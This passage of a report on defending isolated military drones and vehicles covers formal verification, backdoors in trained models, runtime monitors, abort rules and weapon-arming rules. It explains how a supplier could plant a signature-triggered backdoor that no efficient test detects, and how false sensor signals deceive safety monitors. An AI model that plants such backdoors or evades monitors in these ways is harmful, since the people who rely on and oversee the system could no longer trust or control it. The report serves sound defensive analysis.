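| Both aircraft after Phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera software | They destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in flight but could not escape from that part or disturb the flying |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Rogue camera software, and a virus from a USB stick used in maintenance | They compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

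The original quadcopter was easy to hijack. The red team connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues suggest the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out.

In Phase 1, the engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a programming language that prevents memory errors such as the overflow described above. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message it received would eventually take effect at the motor controller. Jamming could still stop a message from reaching the quadcopter. The rebuilt aircraft had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code but only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by GPS.

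Few manufacturers can replace all their software, so Phase 2 tested a mixture. The mission computer ran seL4 with two compartments. One held the critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other held a camera application and ordinary Linux, an operating system with no such proofs. The red team received administrator access to the Linux compartment, as though it had already broken in. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

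Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, although they were not specialists in formal methods. In Klein and colleagues' simplified account, the engineers first put the whole existing mission system inside one compartment, which added no security. They then split it into several compartments and rewrote the most critical ones. The camera software stayed as it was, and the designers assumed that somebody would break into it.

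This is valuable for an isolated vehicle because containment does not depend on detection. The helicopter could survive the virus whether or not anything aboard detected it.

The red team's failure is strong evidence, because the same kind of team with the same time had broken into every vehicle at the start. But six weeks is short compared with the years a hostile state could spend on a captured aircraft. The programme also excluded physical attacks in its first two phases and assumed throughout that the hardware was correct. Neither account mentions an attempt to feed the aircraft false satellite signals.

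DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which developed tools for designing this kind of resilience into a system from the start. A later programme, PROVERS, aims to help ordinary software engineers produce proofs and repair them when the code changes.

### What the proofs assume

A proof about software assumes that the processor behaves as described, so the result may not hold on a chip that behaves differently. A corrupt supplier who altered the processor could therefore defeat seL4 even though its proofs are still valid.

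The configuration also has to be right. A system the size of the quadcopter's contains tens of thousands of internal objects and permissions, and one wrong permission could let the camera software reach the flight controls. Klein and colleagues used a tool that generates these settings from a diagram of the design, along with a proof that the settings match the diagram. At the time, their proof of the program that applies the settings at start-up covered a precise model of the program but not its code. They also assumed that nobody could guess the cryptographic keys. Their proofs do not cover timing channels, through which one program obtains a secret by measuring how long another takes to do something.

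Testing has found bugs in these places. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr's team tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, in a part the proof did not cover and in the compiler's description of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent testing the proved part revealed no errors of the kind the team found in every other compiler. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test of a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data. Random inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. The verified program needs this supporting code to run.

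The specification may be wrong too. A proof that a drone always turns back when its link fails would also prove that the Ukrainian unit's trick of switching a jammer on and off works against that drone. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

### Cheaper proofs in 2026

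The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine improving the proof tools. The proof is 480,000 lines long, nearly 50 times the length of the kernel's code, and few drone makers could afford the 20 person-years of work that the proof and its tools took.

AI systems have made some kinds of proof much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random or distorted data to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a general statement about all inputs and then proved it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной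 верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and the attempt exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files.

These proofs establish less about each program than the seL4 proofs do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that the program will finish without a crash or memory error, but not that its output is correct, so an image decoder could satisfy such a proof and still return the wrong picture.

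Libraries that decode images and messages are often the first software on a vehicle to handle data from outside. A memory error in one of them can let an adversary take control of the computer by sending a false message. A proof that no input can cause such an error rules out this attack, provided that the vehicle's processor matches the model used in the proof.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the complete behaviour of a program on 64-bit x86 processors. These processors are much more common than the type in Anthropic's study, but harder to model. Like Anthropic's proofs, this one is about the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) credits AI with making formal verification mainstream, but warns that systems described as formally verified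 can still have bugs.

### Correct software with false inputs

Software proved to meet its specification can still crash a drone if the sensor readings it relies on are false. Suppose the specification requires the drone to descend when its altimeter reads above 30 metres and climb when it reads below 30. If an adversary adds 40 metres to every reading, the altimeter shows 70 when the drone is at 30 metres, so the drone descends. Just above the ground the altimeter still shows about 40, so the software keeps commanding a descent, as specified, until the drone hits the ground.

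The engineers could instead try to prove something about the true altitude, such as that the drone never goes below 20 metres, but they would have to assume a limit on the altimeter's error. They might prove that the drone never goes below 20 metres if the altimeter is accurate to within 5 metres. The adversary's 40-metre error violates that assumption, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this flight.

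The Little Bird has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An intruder in the camera's compartment cannot change the mission software, but it can send it false data through the permitted channel. Klein and colleagues therefore stress that the mission software has to validate the data it receives. It would need checks like the residual test, which have the limits that Pasqualetti and colleagues proved.

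### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Trained models are harder to verify than ordinary software because nobody can write a complete specification for most of them. For example, nobody can define a tank exactly in terms of pixels. Buyers can test a model on examples or examine its weights, the numbers set during training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can defeat both methods in some cases.

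Suppose a navy pays a company to train a model that labels objects +1 for a ship and −1 for anything else. Honest training would produce a model h. The dishonest company delivers a different model, g, and keeps a secret key. With the key it can change any input x very slightly into an input x′ for which

g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish g from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

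A company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model it trains. It adds a hidden check that looks for a valid signature in inconspicuous details of the input and, if there is one, overrides the model's label. The company can make such signatures with its key, but a tester would have to forge one to trigger the check. With a signature scheme of ordinary strength, that would take about 10²² years at a billion inputs a second. The model is otherwise as accurate as before, so it passes any test on normal examples.

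This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, although nobody has proved it. If they did not, a vehicle would be no safer, because digital signatures would also fail and the vehicle could not authenticate its software or its orders.

The signature method hides the backdoor only from testers who query the model without looking inside. Someone who examines the model's structure might recognise the signature check, but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

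Goldwasser and colleagues also found backdoors that even a tester with all the weights and training data cannot detect. To plant one, the company runs the navy's chosen training procedure on the navy's data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. For one type of network, detecting the change would require solving lattice problems, which researchers also use as the basis for codes meant to resist quantum computers. For another, it would require solving sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern hidden in random data. Unlike with the signature method, anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on others.

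Both types of network have only one hidden layer. The image recognisers on modern vehicles have many, and training usually changes their initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive training. The theorems also do not imply that every backdoor is undetectable, and practical methods find cruder ones.

An adversary would also have to get the trigger into the model's input. The theorems deal with exact digital inputs, but a pattern painted on a ship reaches the camera at varying angles and in varying light. A single wrong bit invalidates an ordinary digital signature, although error-correcting codes could make the trigger more tolerant of errors. Isolation would not protect the vehicle from a trigger that worked through the camera. Adversarial images also arrive through the camera, but a model that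 resists them can still contain a backdoor.

A buyer can make tampering harder by providing the random numbers used in training and demanding a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The proof helps only when the buyer already knows how to train the model and is paying just for computing power. Training the delivered model a little further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs but stays unchanged when trained further by the usual method.

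An armed force that trains its own models still depends on its training data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding clean examples to poisoned data can make a backdoor stronger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

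Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so that with n = 100 the sum of 77 and 73 is 50. P gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and the defender does not know which. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and calculates

(x + u) + (y − u)

using P for all three operations. If an adversary has arranged for P to fail on 20 + 30, the defender might pick u = 57. P then calculates 20 + 57 = 77, 30 − 57 = 73 and 77 + 73 = 50, which is the right answer, and it never receives the sum 20 + 30. If errors in the three steps are independent, all three are right about 61% of the time. The defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the right answer fails to win a majority less than 1% of the time.

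The method works because addition has a known structure, which lets the defender replace one chosen question with several random ones. An adversary can corrupt a few particular answers but not most of them, because the program would then fail ordinary tests. Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to trained models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. The defender does not need to see the model's weights or trust the supplier.

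Recognising a ship in a photograph has no known structure of this kind, because nobody has a formula that derives the right label for one picture from the labels of random other pictures. The 2024 paper also shows that secure removal is impossible without some assumption about the data. The method might therefore suit a model that estimates fuel use from speed and load, but it does not yet protect models that identify targets.

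A simpler idea is to add random noise to many copies of the input and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change the adversary makes to the input. But an adversary who knows the noise level can make a bigger change, and too much noise makes the model useless on normal inputs. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious supplier can corrupt the answers for all the inputs close to a chosen one, so averaging those answers also gives the wrong result.

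### Limiting a model with a simple monitor

Designers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still restrict its effect on the vehicle through runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over near a safety limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known form, Simplex, in the 1990s. It combines the complex controller with a basic backup that engineers can analyse fully, and a switch that chooses between them.

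The switch must hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can do this. The switch leaves the complex controller in control only if the vehicle is certain to be in that region at the next check.

Take a drone that must not cross a boundary. It can fly at up to 20 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and checks its position every tenth of a second. If v is its top speed, T the time between checks and a its braking rate, the distance it needs is

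v × T + v² / (2a) = 2 + 50 = 52 metres

Whenever the drone is within 52 metres of the boundary, the monitor hands control to the backup, which brakes the drone. This happens whatever commands the complex controller sends, even if that controller is a model with an undetectable backdoor, as long as it cannot bypass the monitor. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and whatever prevents the complex controller from interfering with them.

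HACMS used such a monitor in its last phase. The engineers gave the Little Bird a geofence, software that overrides everything else to keep the helicopter inside a set area. They proved the geofence correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malware loaded by a dishonest maintenance worker nor a camera that came with malware could make the helicopter leave that area. Siil designed a "resilience module" for underwater vehicles that checks the plan before a mission, monitors progress and issues warnings. As a last resort, it permanently overrides the software it supervises.

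A monitor can enforce only limits that it can measure. It can stop a weapon from firing outside a certain area, but to check whether a target is a tank, it would need its own trained recogniser. That recogniser could have the same flaws as the one it was checking.

### When the monitor is deceived

The 52-metre calculation assumes that the monitor knows where the drone is. Engineers can allow for ordinary errors by widening the margin. If satellite positions are accurate to within 20 metres, the monitor should switch at 72 metres. But if a false signal makes the drone appear 200 metres further inside the boundary than it is, the drone is already 128 metres outside when the monitor calculates that 72 metres remain. It may travel another 52 metres before it stops, ending up 180 metres outside even though the monitor and the backup both worked as their designers proved they would.

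The adversary can also shift the reported position the other way. If a false signal makes a drone well inside its area appear about to cross the northern boundary, a backup designed to fly away from the boundary will take it south. The complex controller may have correctly rejected the signal after comparing it with a camera, but the monitor has priority. The adversary can therefore use a safeguard against controller faults to overrule a controller that is working correctly. A permanent override is riskier still, because one brief false signal could take the controller out of use for the rest of the mission.

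Designers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor an independent reference, such as a pressure gauge for a depth limit. They can also choose limits that need very little information. A timer that cuts the motors after 30 minutes keeps a drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second within 36 kilometres of its launch point in still air, even if its satellite receiver gives a false position. This works only if the timer has its own clock, independent of satellite time. Wind could carry the drone further, and 36 kilometres is a much looser limit than a geofence.

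## What to do when compromise is suspected but not confirmed

An isolated vehicle will sometimes have inconclusive evidence of an attack. A residual crosses its threshold, or a message appears on the internal network at the wrong moment, and the cause could be an adversary, a fault or chance. The vehicle has to choose a response based on the evidence it has, even if that response is to carry on as normal. Its designers therefore have to decide before launch how much suspicion justifies each response.

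### How many alarms are false

Suppose an underwater vehicle runs ten tests a second for 30 days, or about 26 million tests. If a healthy vehicle fails only one test in a million, it still raises about 26 false alarms, nearly one a day. To have one false alarm in every 100 missions, the designers would need a false alarm rate of about one in 2.6 billion tests. They could reach that rate by raising the alarm thresholds, but the vehicle would then miss more real attacks.

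Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. This is because attacks are rare. Suppose that the designers combine all the tests into one alarm per mission, which detects 95% of attacks and goes off on 5% of missions without one. If the adversary attacks 1% of missions, 10,000 missions turn out like this:

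| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not attacked | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 16% chance of attack. Expecting a probability closer to 95% means ignoring how few missions the adversary attacks, which is the base-rate fallacy.

The alarm is still useful, since it raises the chance of attack from 1% to 16%. If a second check of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 78%, provided the two checks make their mistakes independently. Running the first check again would add much less, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

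The 1% attack rate is the hardest of these numbers to justify, because the adversary chooses how often to attack. If it attacked 10% of missions, the same alarm would mean a 68% chance of attack. A vehicle near a hostile coast should therefore respond to an alarm more readily than one in the open ocean, though an adversary who knew this might attack in the open ocean instead.

### When to abort

Let p be the chance that the vehicle is compromised, V the loss from aborting when it is not, and L the loss from continuing when it is. Suppose that the right choice costs nothing in either case. Aborting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)V, and continuing has an expected loss of pL. Aborting is better when

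pL > (1 − p)V, or p > V / (V + L)

If V is 1 and L is 9, the vehicle should abort when p exceeds 10%. Assuming every attack in the example leads to a compromise, p is 16% after an alarm, so the vehicle should abort. If L is 4, the threshold is 20% and the vehicle should continue despite the alarm.

The table confirms this. With L at 9, aborting at every alarm gives a total loss of 540 (495 from false alarms and 45 from the five missed attacks), compared with 900 for ignoring every alarm. With L at 4, the total loss is 515 for aborting and 400 for ignoring.

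V and L are difficult to put on one scale when L includes people whom a compromised weapon might kill. If L were 10,000 times V, the threshold would be about 0.01%. Even a mission without an alarm has a 0.05% chance of compromise, so the rule would imply that nobody should launch the vehicle.

The rule also assumes that aborting works, but an intruder who controls the main computer may be able to block the command. If aborting succeeds on only a fraction r of compromised vehicles, the threshold becomes V / (V + rL). With L at 9 and r at one half, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%, so the vehicle should continue after the same alarm. Making the abort mechanism more reliable can matter as much as making the detector more accurate.

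The vehicle can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes a detector useless, and analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative. Waiting suits a survey vehicle with days to spare, but a missile may reach its target before the next useful reading.

### Comparing the responses

Aborting can mean several things, and some responses fall short of it.

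| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Main weakness if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | None | The adversary keeps steering the vehicle |
| Shed functions, such as a receiver or the use of weapons | Lower performance | The adversary may be using a function that is still on |
| Hold position | Time and energy | The vehicle needs to know its true position, and is easier to find |
| Return | The rest of the mission | A false position can send the vehicle to the wrong place |
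| Erase secrets | The vehicle can no longer read its orders or prove its identity | An intruder may already have copied them |
| Disable itself | The vehicle | An intruder may block the command |

Each response has its own threshold. Suppose that ignoring the satellite receiver causes a loss of 0.1 but would prevent the entire loss of 9 that a false signal would cause. The vehicle should then ignore the receiver whenever the chance of spoofing exceeds about 1%. It can also start using the receiver again later, whereas it cannot recover an erased key. Designers can therefore set low thresholds for reversible responses that cause little loss, and much higher ones for erasing secrets or self-destruction.

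The best response also depends on what the adversary has attacked. If the satellite signal is false, returning home is risky because the vehicle may navigate by that signal. In Iran's unconfirmed account of the RQ-170's capture, the drone landed in the wrong country while trying to return to base. If an intruder controls the navigation computer, ignoring the satellite signal does not help.

Erasing secrets is most useful when the adversary is about to capture the vehicle. It protects other vehicles that share the same codes.

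### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a harmless state, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system continues its essential work after a fault. A lift can be fail-safe because it can stop between floors, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

Many underwater vehicles can fail safe by dropping a weight and floating to the surface. Siil included this response in a simulated tourist submarine. His design assumes that an attacker can do anything to the submarine's main software, so a resilience module supervises that software, and every motor command has to pass through the module. When the module takes over, it can stop the propellers and release ballast. Siil intended this response to represent a mechanical system because that would provide the highest assurance.

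Surfacing ends the tour and could leave the passengers far from shore, so Siil also designed a module that returns the submarine to the pier and a more capable one that finishes the tour itself. He considered storing every route for the second module in advance. Five sights allow 325 possible tours, counting shorter ones and different orders, but ten allow almost ten million, so he had the simulated module plan its own routes. It used simple methods that he was confident engineers could build to a high standard of assurance. Planning routes makes the module more useful but adds software that could have flaws.

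In Siil's scenario, surfacing is the safe state for a tourist submarine, which can ask a harbour service to clear the surface first. An isolated vehicle could not ask, and might hit a ship. Surfacing would also reveal a naval drone that was trying to hide, which may put it in danger.

Drones have similar procedures for when they lose their link, whether or not an adversary caused the loss. Many hover, return home or land automatically, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a page for pilots in training. Returning home requires working navigation, which jamming may also have disrupted. *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency* (Jung and Nag, 2020) describes nine requirements that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed with industry and universities for managing communications and navigation problems.

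Large drones that share airspace with airliners need a more detailed plan. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare losing a link to losing a phone call as a train enters a tunnel. The sound deteriorates before the call drops, so it is hard to tell exactly when contact ended. A 2020 proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization therefore sets a decision time, which is how long the drone waits before treating the link as lost. It is 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere.

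The drone then changes its transponder code to 7400 so that air traffic controllers know what has happened. It generally continues on its route for a set period to give them time to move other aircraft out of its way. Under US guidance from 2023, a drone that is already descending towards its destination flies to the last point controllers cleared it to reach, then to the start of the published approach, and lands.

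Air traffic controllers need to be able to predict what a drone will do when they cannot give it new instructions. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated such drones arriving at a busy cargo airport in Texas, among about 4,700 recorded flights from one day, and counted how many aircraft each drone came too close to. But if a military drone followed a published procedure over hostile territory, the people trying to shoot it down could also predict what it would do.

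Some spacecraft faults trigger a wait for help, and others trigger an automatic recovery. In safe mode, a probe typically switches off its science instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has them, and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. Engineers restored it in time, although a message and its reply took about nine hours. A similar wait during the flyby would have ruined the flyby, so the team had programmed the probe to restart after any fault during it and rejoin the planned sequence. Safe mode works well when help will eventually come, but a vehicle that expects no contact for months also needs a rule for leaving safe mode on its own.

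### Triggering the safe response on purpose

If a vehicle aborts when it detects signs of an attack, an adversary can defeat the mission by producing those signs. This is much easier than steering the vehicle, because even a crude false signal can set off an alarm. The Ukrainian unit used only a jammer to keep Russian drones turning back until they ran out of fuel.

Frequent provocation also makes alarms less informative. Suppose that in the earlier example the adversary sets off the alarm on another 2,000 of the 10,000 missions without compromising those vehicles. Only 95 of the roughly 2,490 alarms now come from compromised vehicles, so an alarm means a 3.8% chance of compromise. With V at 1 and L at 9, this is well below the 10% threshold, and the vehicles should ignore the alarm. The adversary benefits whether or not the designers change the rule, because the old rule lets it stop missions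 with little effort and the new one leaves its serious attacks unanswered.

One reply is that an abandoned mission is still better than a compromised one, because the adversary inflicts a loss of V instead of L. This is convincing for a weapon that might otherwise kill civilians, but less so for a vehicle clearing mines ahead of a fleet, since stopping it may be all the adversary wants.

Another option is to respond more narrowly. A drone that detects a false satellite signal can ignore the receiver and navigate by its inertial sensors and camera, so the adversary has to attack those as well. The drone may then navigate less accurately, and it still needs a rule for abandoning the mission if its position becomes too uncertain.

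Designers can also require two alarms before the system responds, chosen so that no single transmission could set off both, such as one for a false satellite signal and one for an altered file. This makes it harder for an attacker to provoke a response, but the system will also miss more attacks. If two independent checks each catch 95% of attacks, both will catch the same attack only about 90% of the time, and an attack that affects only the satellite receiver would never set off both. Requiring two alarms therefore makes most sense for the most disruptive responses.

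### Restoring a clean state on a schedule

A vehicle that restores its software at regular intervals can remove some intruders without detecting them. An adversary cannot trigger these restorations with false alarms, because they run on a schedule.

In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov designed scheduled recovery for a group of computers that vote on their results. They argue that recovery has to follow a schedule because a compromised computer may appear to behave properly. If recovery waited for an alarm, an intruder could take over one computer after another without raising one, until it controlled enough to defeat the vote.

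Each computer has a watchdog timer that interrupts its work at set times and starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory. An intruder without physical access should not be able to change the timer or the program. The computer then compares its data with the other computers' and replaces anything out of date or corrupt. It also uses a secure chip to set up new communication keys, so an intruder who copied the old ones can no longer impersonate it.

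The computers recover in turn, so that the group keeps working. With four computers, the system can survive any number of intrusions over its lifetime, as long as no more than one computer becomes compromised within a period called the window of vulnerability. Its length is

window = 2 × T_k + T_r

where T_k is the longest time between changes of key and T_r is the longest time between a computer's compromise and its recovery. If the keys change every minute and recovery always comes within six minutes, the window is eight minutes. In tests on a file server, Castro and Liskov achieved windows of two to ten minutes with little delay to users.

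An adversary can lengthen the window by obstructing the messages between the computers. The system can detect a slow recovery and alert an administrator, but an isolated vehicle has no administrator. Its computers can communicate by wire, however, which makes outside interference harder.

A vehicle with only one computer can restart from a protected copy of its software, but it can't get correct data from a second computer, so it may have to discard its estimated position and recalculate it from its sensors. An underwater vehicle can drift safely for a few minutes while it does this, but a small helicopter would crash without a separate flight controller.

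*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) defines a mathematical game that helps to determine how often to restore the software. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer or a secret key. Either can take control at any time by spending resources, but neither knows who is in control until they next move. Each player tries to stay in control for as much of the time as possible while using as few resources as possible.

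Suppose that both move at regular intervals, from random starting times, and that the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. An attack lands at a random moment between two resets, so on average the attacker keeps control for half an interval. This gives

attacker's share of the time = attack rate / (2 × reset rate)

If an intruder gets in once every ten days and the vehicle restores its software daily, the intruder has control 5% of the time, or three days of a 60-day mission. With hourly restoration, the share falls to about 0.2%, or three hours. But if each restart takes five minutes, hourly restoration takes up five days of the mission, compared with five hours for daily restoration.

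Frequent resets can also make attacking pointless. Suppose an attack uses resources that the attacker values as much as 12 hours of control. If resets are less than 24 hours apart, the attack gains less than 12 hours of control on average, so it isn't worthwhile. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make resets require far fewer resources than attacks.

Resets must be unpredictable if the attacker can learn when the last one took place. If the system reset every day at noon, an attacker who knew the schedule could attack just after noon and keep control for almost a full day. Van Dijk and colleagues analyse resets at random intervals, chosen so that the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. They proved that knowing the time of the last reset then gives the attacker no advantage.

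The share of time an intruder controls the system matters less if the intruder needs control only once. An intruder who controls a weapon for 0.2% of a mission may need only the minute when the weapon chooses a target. Designers could restore the software shortly before that moment, but that makes the timing of the restoration easier to predict.

Restoration also leaves the original flaw in place, because the clean copy is the same software that the intruder broke into. If the intruder got in by sending a false message to a faulty receiver, the same message will work again after the restart. Restoration does not stop deception either, because the false signal comes from outside the vehicle.

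Castro and Liskov acknowledge that without varied software their method helps mainly against random or ageing faults and against attacks that take longer than the window. They suggest automatically producing a slightly different version of the software at each recovery, so that an attacker has only a limited time to break each one. A vehicle could leave with many versions already loaded, but a design flaw would probably appear in all of them.

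Isolation makes restoration more valuable in some cases. If malicious software came aboard on a maintenance laptop and exists only in memory that the restart clears, it cannot return while the vehicle is at sea unless the adversary is close enough to transmit to the vehicle. Malicious software stored in a file that survives the restart can also return.

### Conditions that a weapon must meet before it can arm

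Designers can also block dangerous actions by default and allow them only when the vehicle has positive evidence. The vehicle then doesn't take these actions when in doubt, and nobody has to set an alarm threshold for them.

Nuclear weapons have used this principle for decades. Their environmental sensing devices are switches that respond to the physical conditions of an intended flight. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that they are typically accelerometers or barometers. In the W76-1, a US submarine-launched warhead, an accelerometer closes several circuits in response to the missile's boost phase, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* (2013). If the missile doesn't perform as required, the circuits stay open.

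Sandia Lab News also described a miniature device that controls light instead of an electric current. The light bounces around in a locked chamber until the device senses the right acceleration. A mirror then directs the light to a photocell, which supplies the power the firing system needs to work.

Flight conditions alone cannot show that somebody released a bomb deliberately, because an accident can produce the same conditions. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, ask how a bomb could detect whether its release was intended. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. Weaver cites a later memo in which an engineer concluded that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch prevented that bomb from exploding.

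Modern US weapons therefore need evidence of human intent as well. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains that each firing system has two independent "stronglinks", rugged mechanical switches that open a path for energy only after receiving the right pattern of pulses. One pattern indicates that the weapon has followed its expected trajectory. A person has to enter the other, and the weapon cannot store it, so malicious software aboard could not find it there before someone entered it.

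A stronglink usually allows only one attempt and locks if the pattern is wrong. Plummer and Greenwood write that a pattern often has 24 steps, each driven by one of two mechanisms. That allows about 17 million patterns, so a random signal is very unlikely to match.

These devices also make a weapon more likely to fail when its owners want it to work. In the late 1950s, the US Army opposed adding environmental sensors to missile warheads because another switch would reduce reliability. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem, because the weapon must always work when its owners intend it to and never otherwise. In the abort rule, L is so large for an accidental nuclear explosion that designers accept some failures in authorised use.

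Isolated conventional weapons could apply the same principle, using conditions their operators set before launch. Acceleration is a good condition because an adversary can hardly imitate a launch from a distance, but satellite position is a poor one because a false signal can supply it. Conditions can also expire, for example when an independent clock reaches a time limit. This would make it easier to comply with rules that require a weapon to end an engagement it cannot complete within its limits.

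The expected flight is evidence only that the launch was deliberate and the weapon has travelled as planned. A missile can meet every arming condition and still misidentify a decoy or a civilian vehicle as its target.

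## Military rules for weapons out of contact, and the dispute over them

Arming conditions determine whether a weapon may become dangerous, but not how far it may then travel or how long it may search. Governments were already writing rules on this in 1907 for sea mines and torpedoes, which nobody could call back.

### Mines and torpedoes in 1907

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, where they went on sinking civilian boats after the war ended. Delegates at the Second Hague Peace Conference responded with Hague Convention VIII. Its preamble, in the text that the US State Department publishes, describes a ban on automatic contact mines as impossible at the time, so the delegates restricted them instead. Article I contains three rules:

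- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

None of these rules requires the weapon to judge anything. A mine can comply with a simple mechanism that floods its casing after an hour, without detecting whether a ship is hostile or whether anyone has tampered with it. The time limit also restricts how far the mine can drift while armed, without any need for navigation. In a current of 2 knots, it drifts about 3.7 kilometres before it becomes harmless.

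The rules for mines that stay at anchor are weaker. Under Article III, the warring states must do their "utmost" to make these mines harmless within a limited time, which the article does not define. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipping as soon as military needs permit. A state could therefore leave a live minefield unwatched and unannounced for months without clearly breaching the article.

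The convention binds its parties only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. Partly for this reason, it has never strictly applied in any war since, according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, which effectively excludes magnetic and acoustic mines. The article nevertheless finds that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their consistent practice.

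### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known modern rules for autonomous weapons are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a treaty or a vote in Congress.

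Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries, who study the weapon and change their methods. The design must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that interference could cause, and testers must repeat cyber tests as development continues. Each engagement must stay within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must terminate the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

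An isolated weapon can only terminate. The directive doesn't specify what terminating involves, which depends on the weapon. A drone that is still searching can hold its fire, but a missile in its final dive has to come down somewhere. The Hague rule for torpedoes was more exact because it required the weapon itself to become harmless.

The directive defines failure unusually broadly, including jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks, supply-chain infiltration and degraded communications, as well as coding errors and human mistakes. Designers must therefore address both deception and intrusion. But under the same definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. The Pentagon thus did not claim that a weapon can rule out compromise, and it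 left senior officials to decide how much risk to accept.

Some of the other safeguards work only while the weapon is in contact. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Engineers can use what they learn from one weapon's failure to correct the others in the depot, but they can't correct a weapon that is out of contact.

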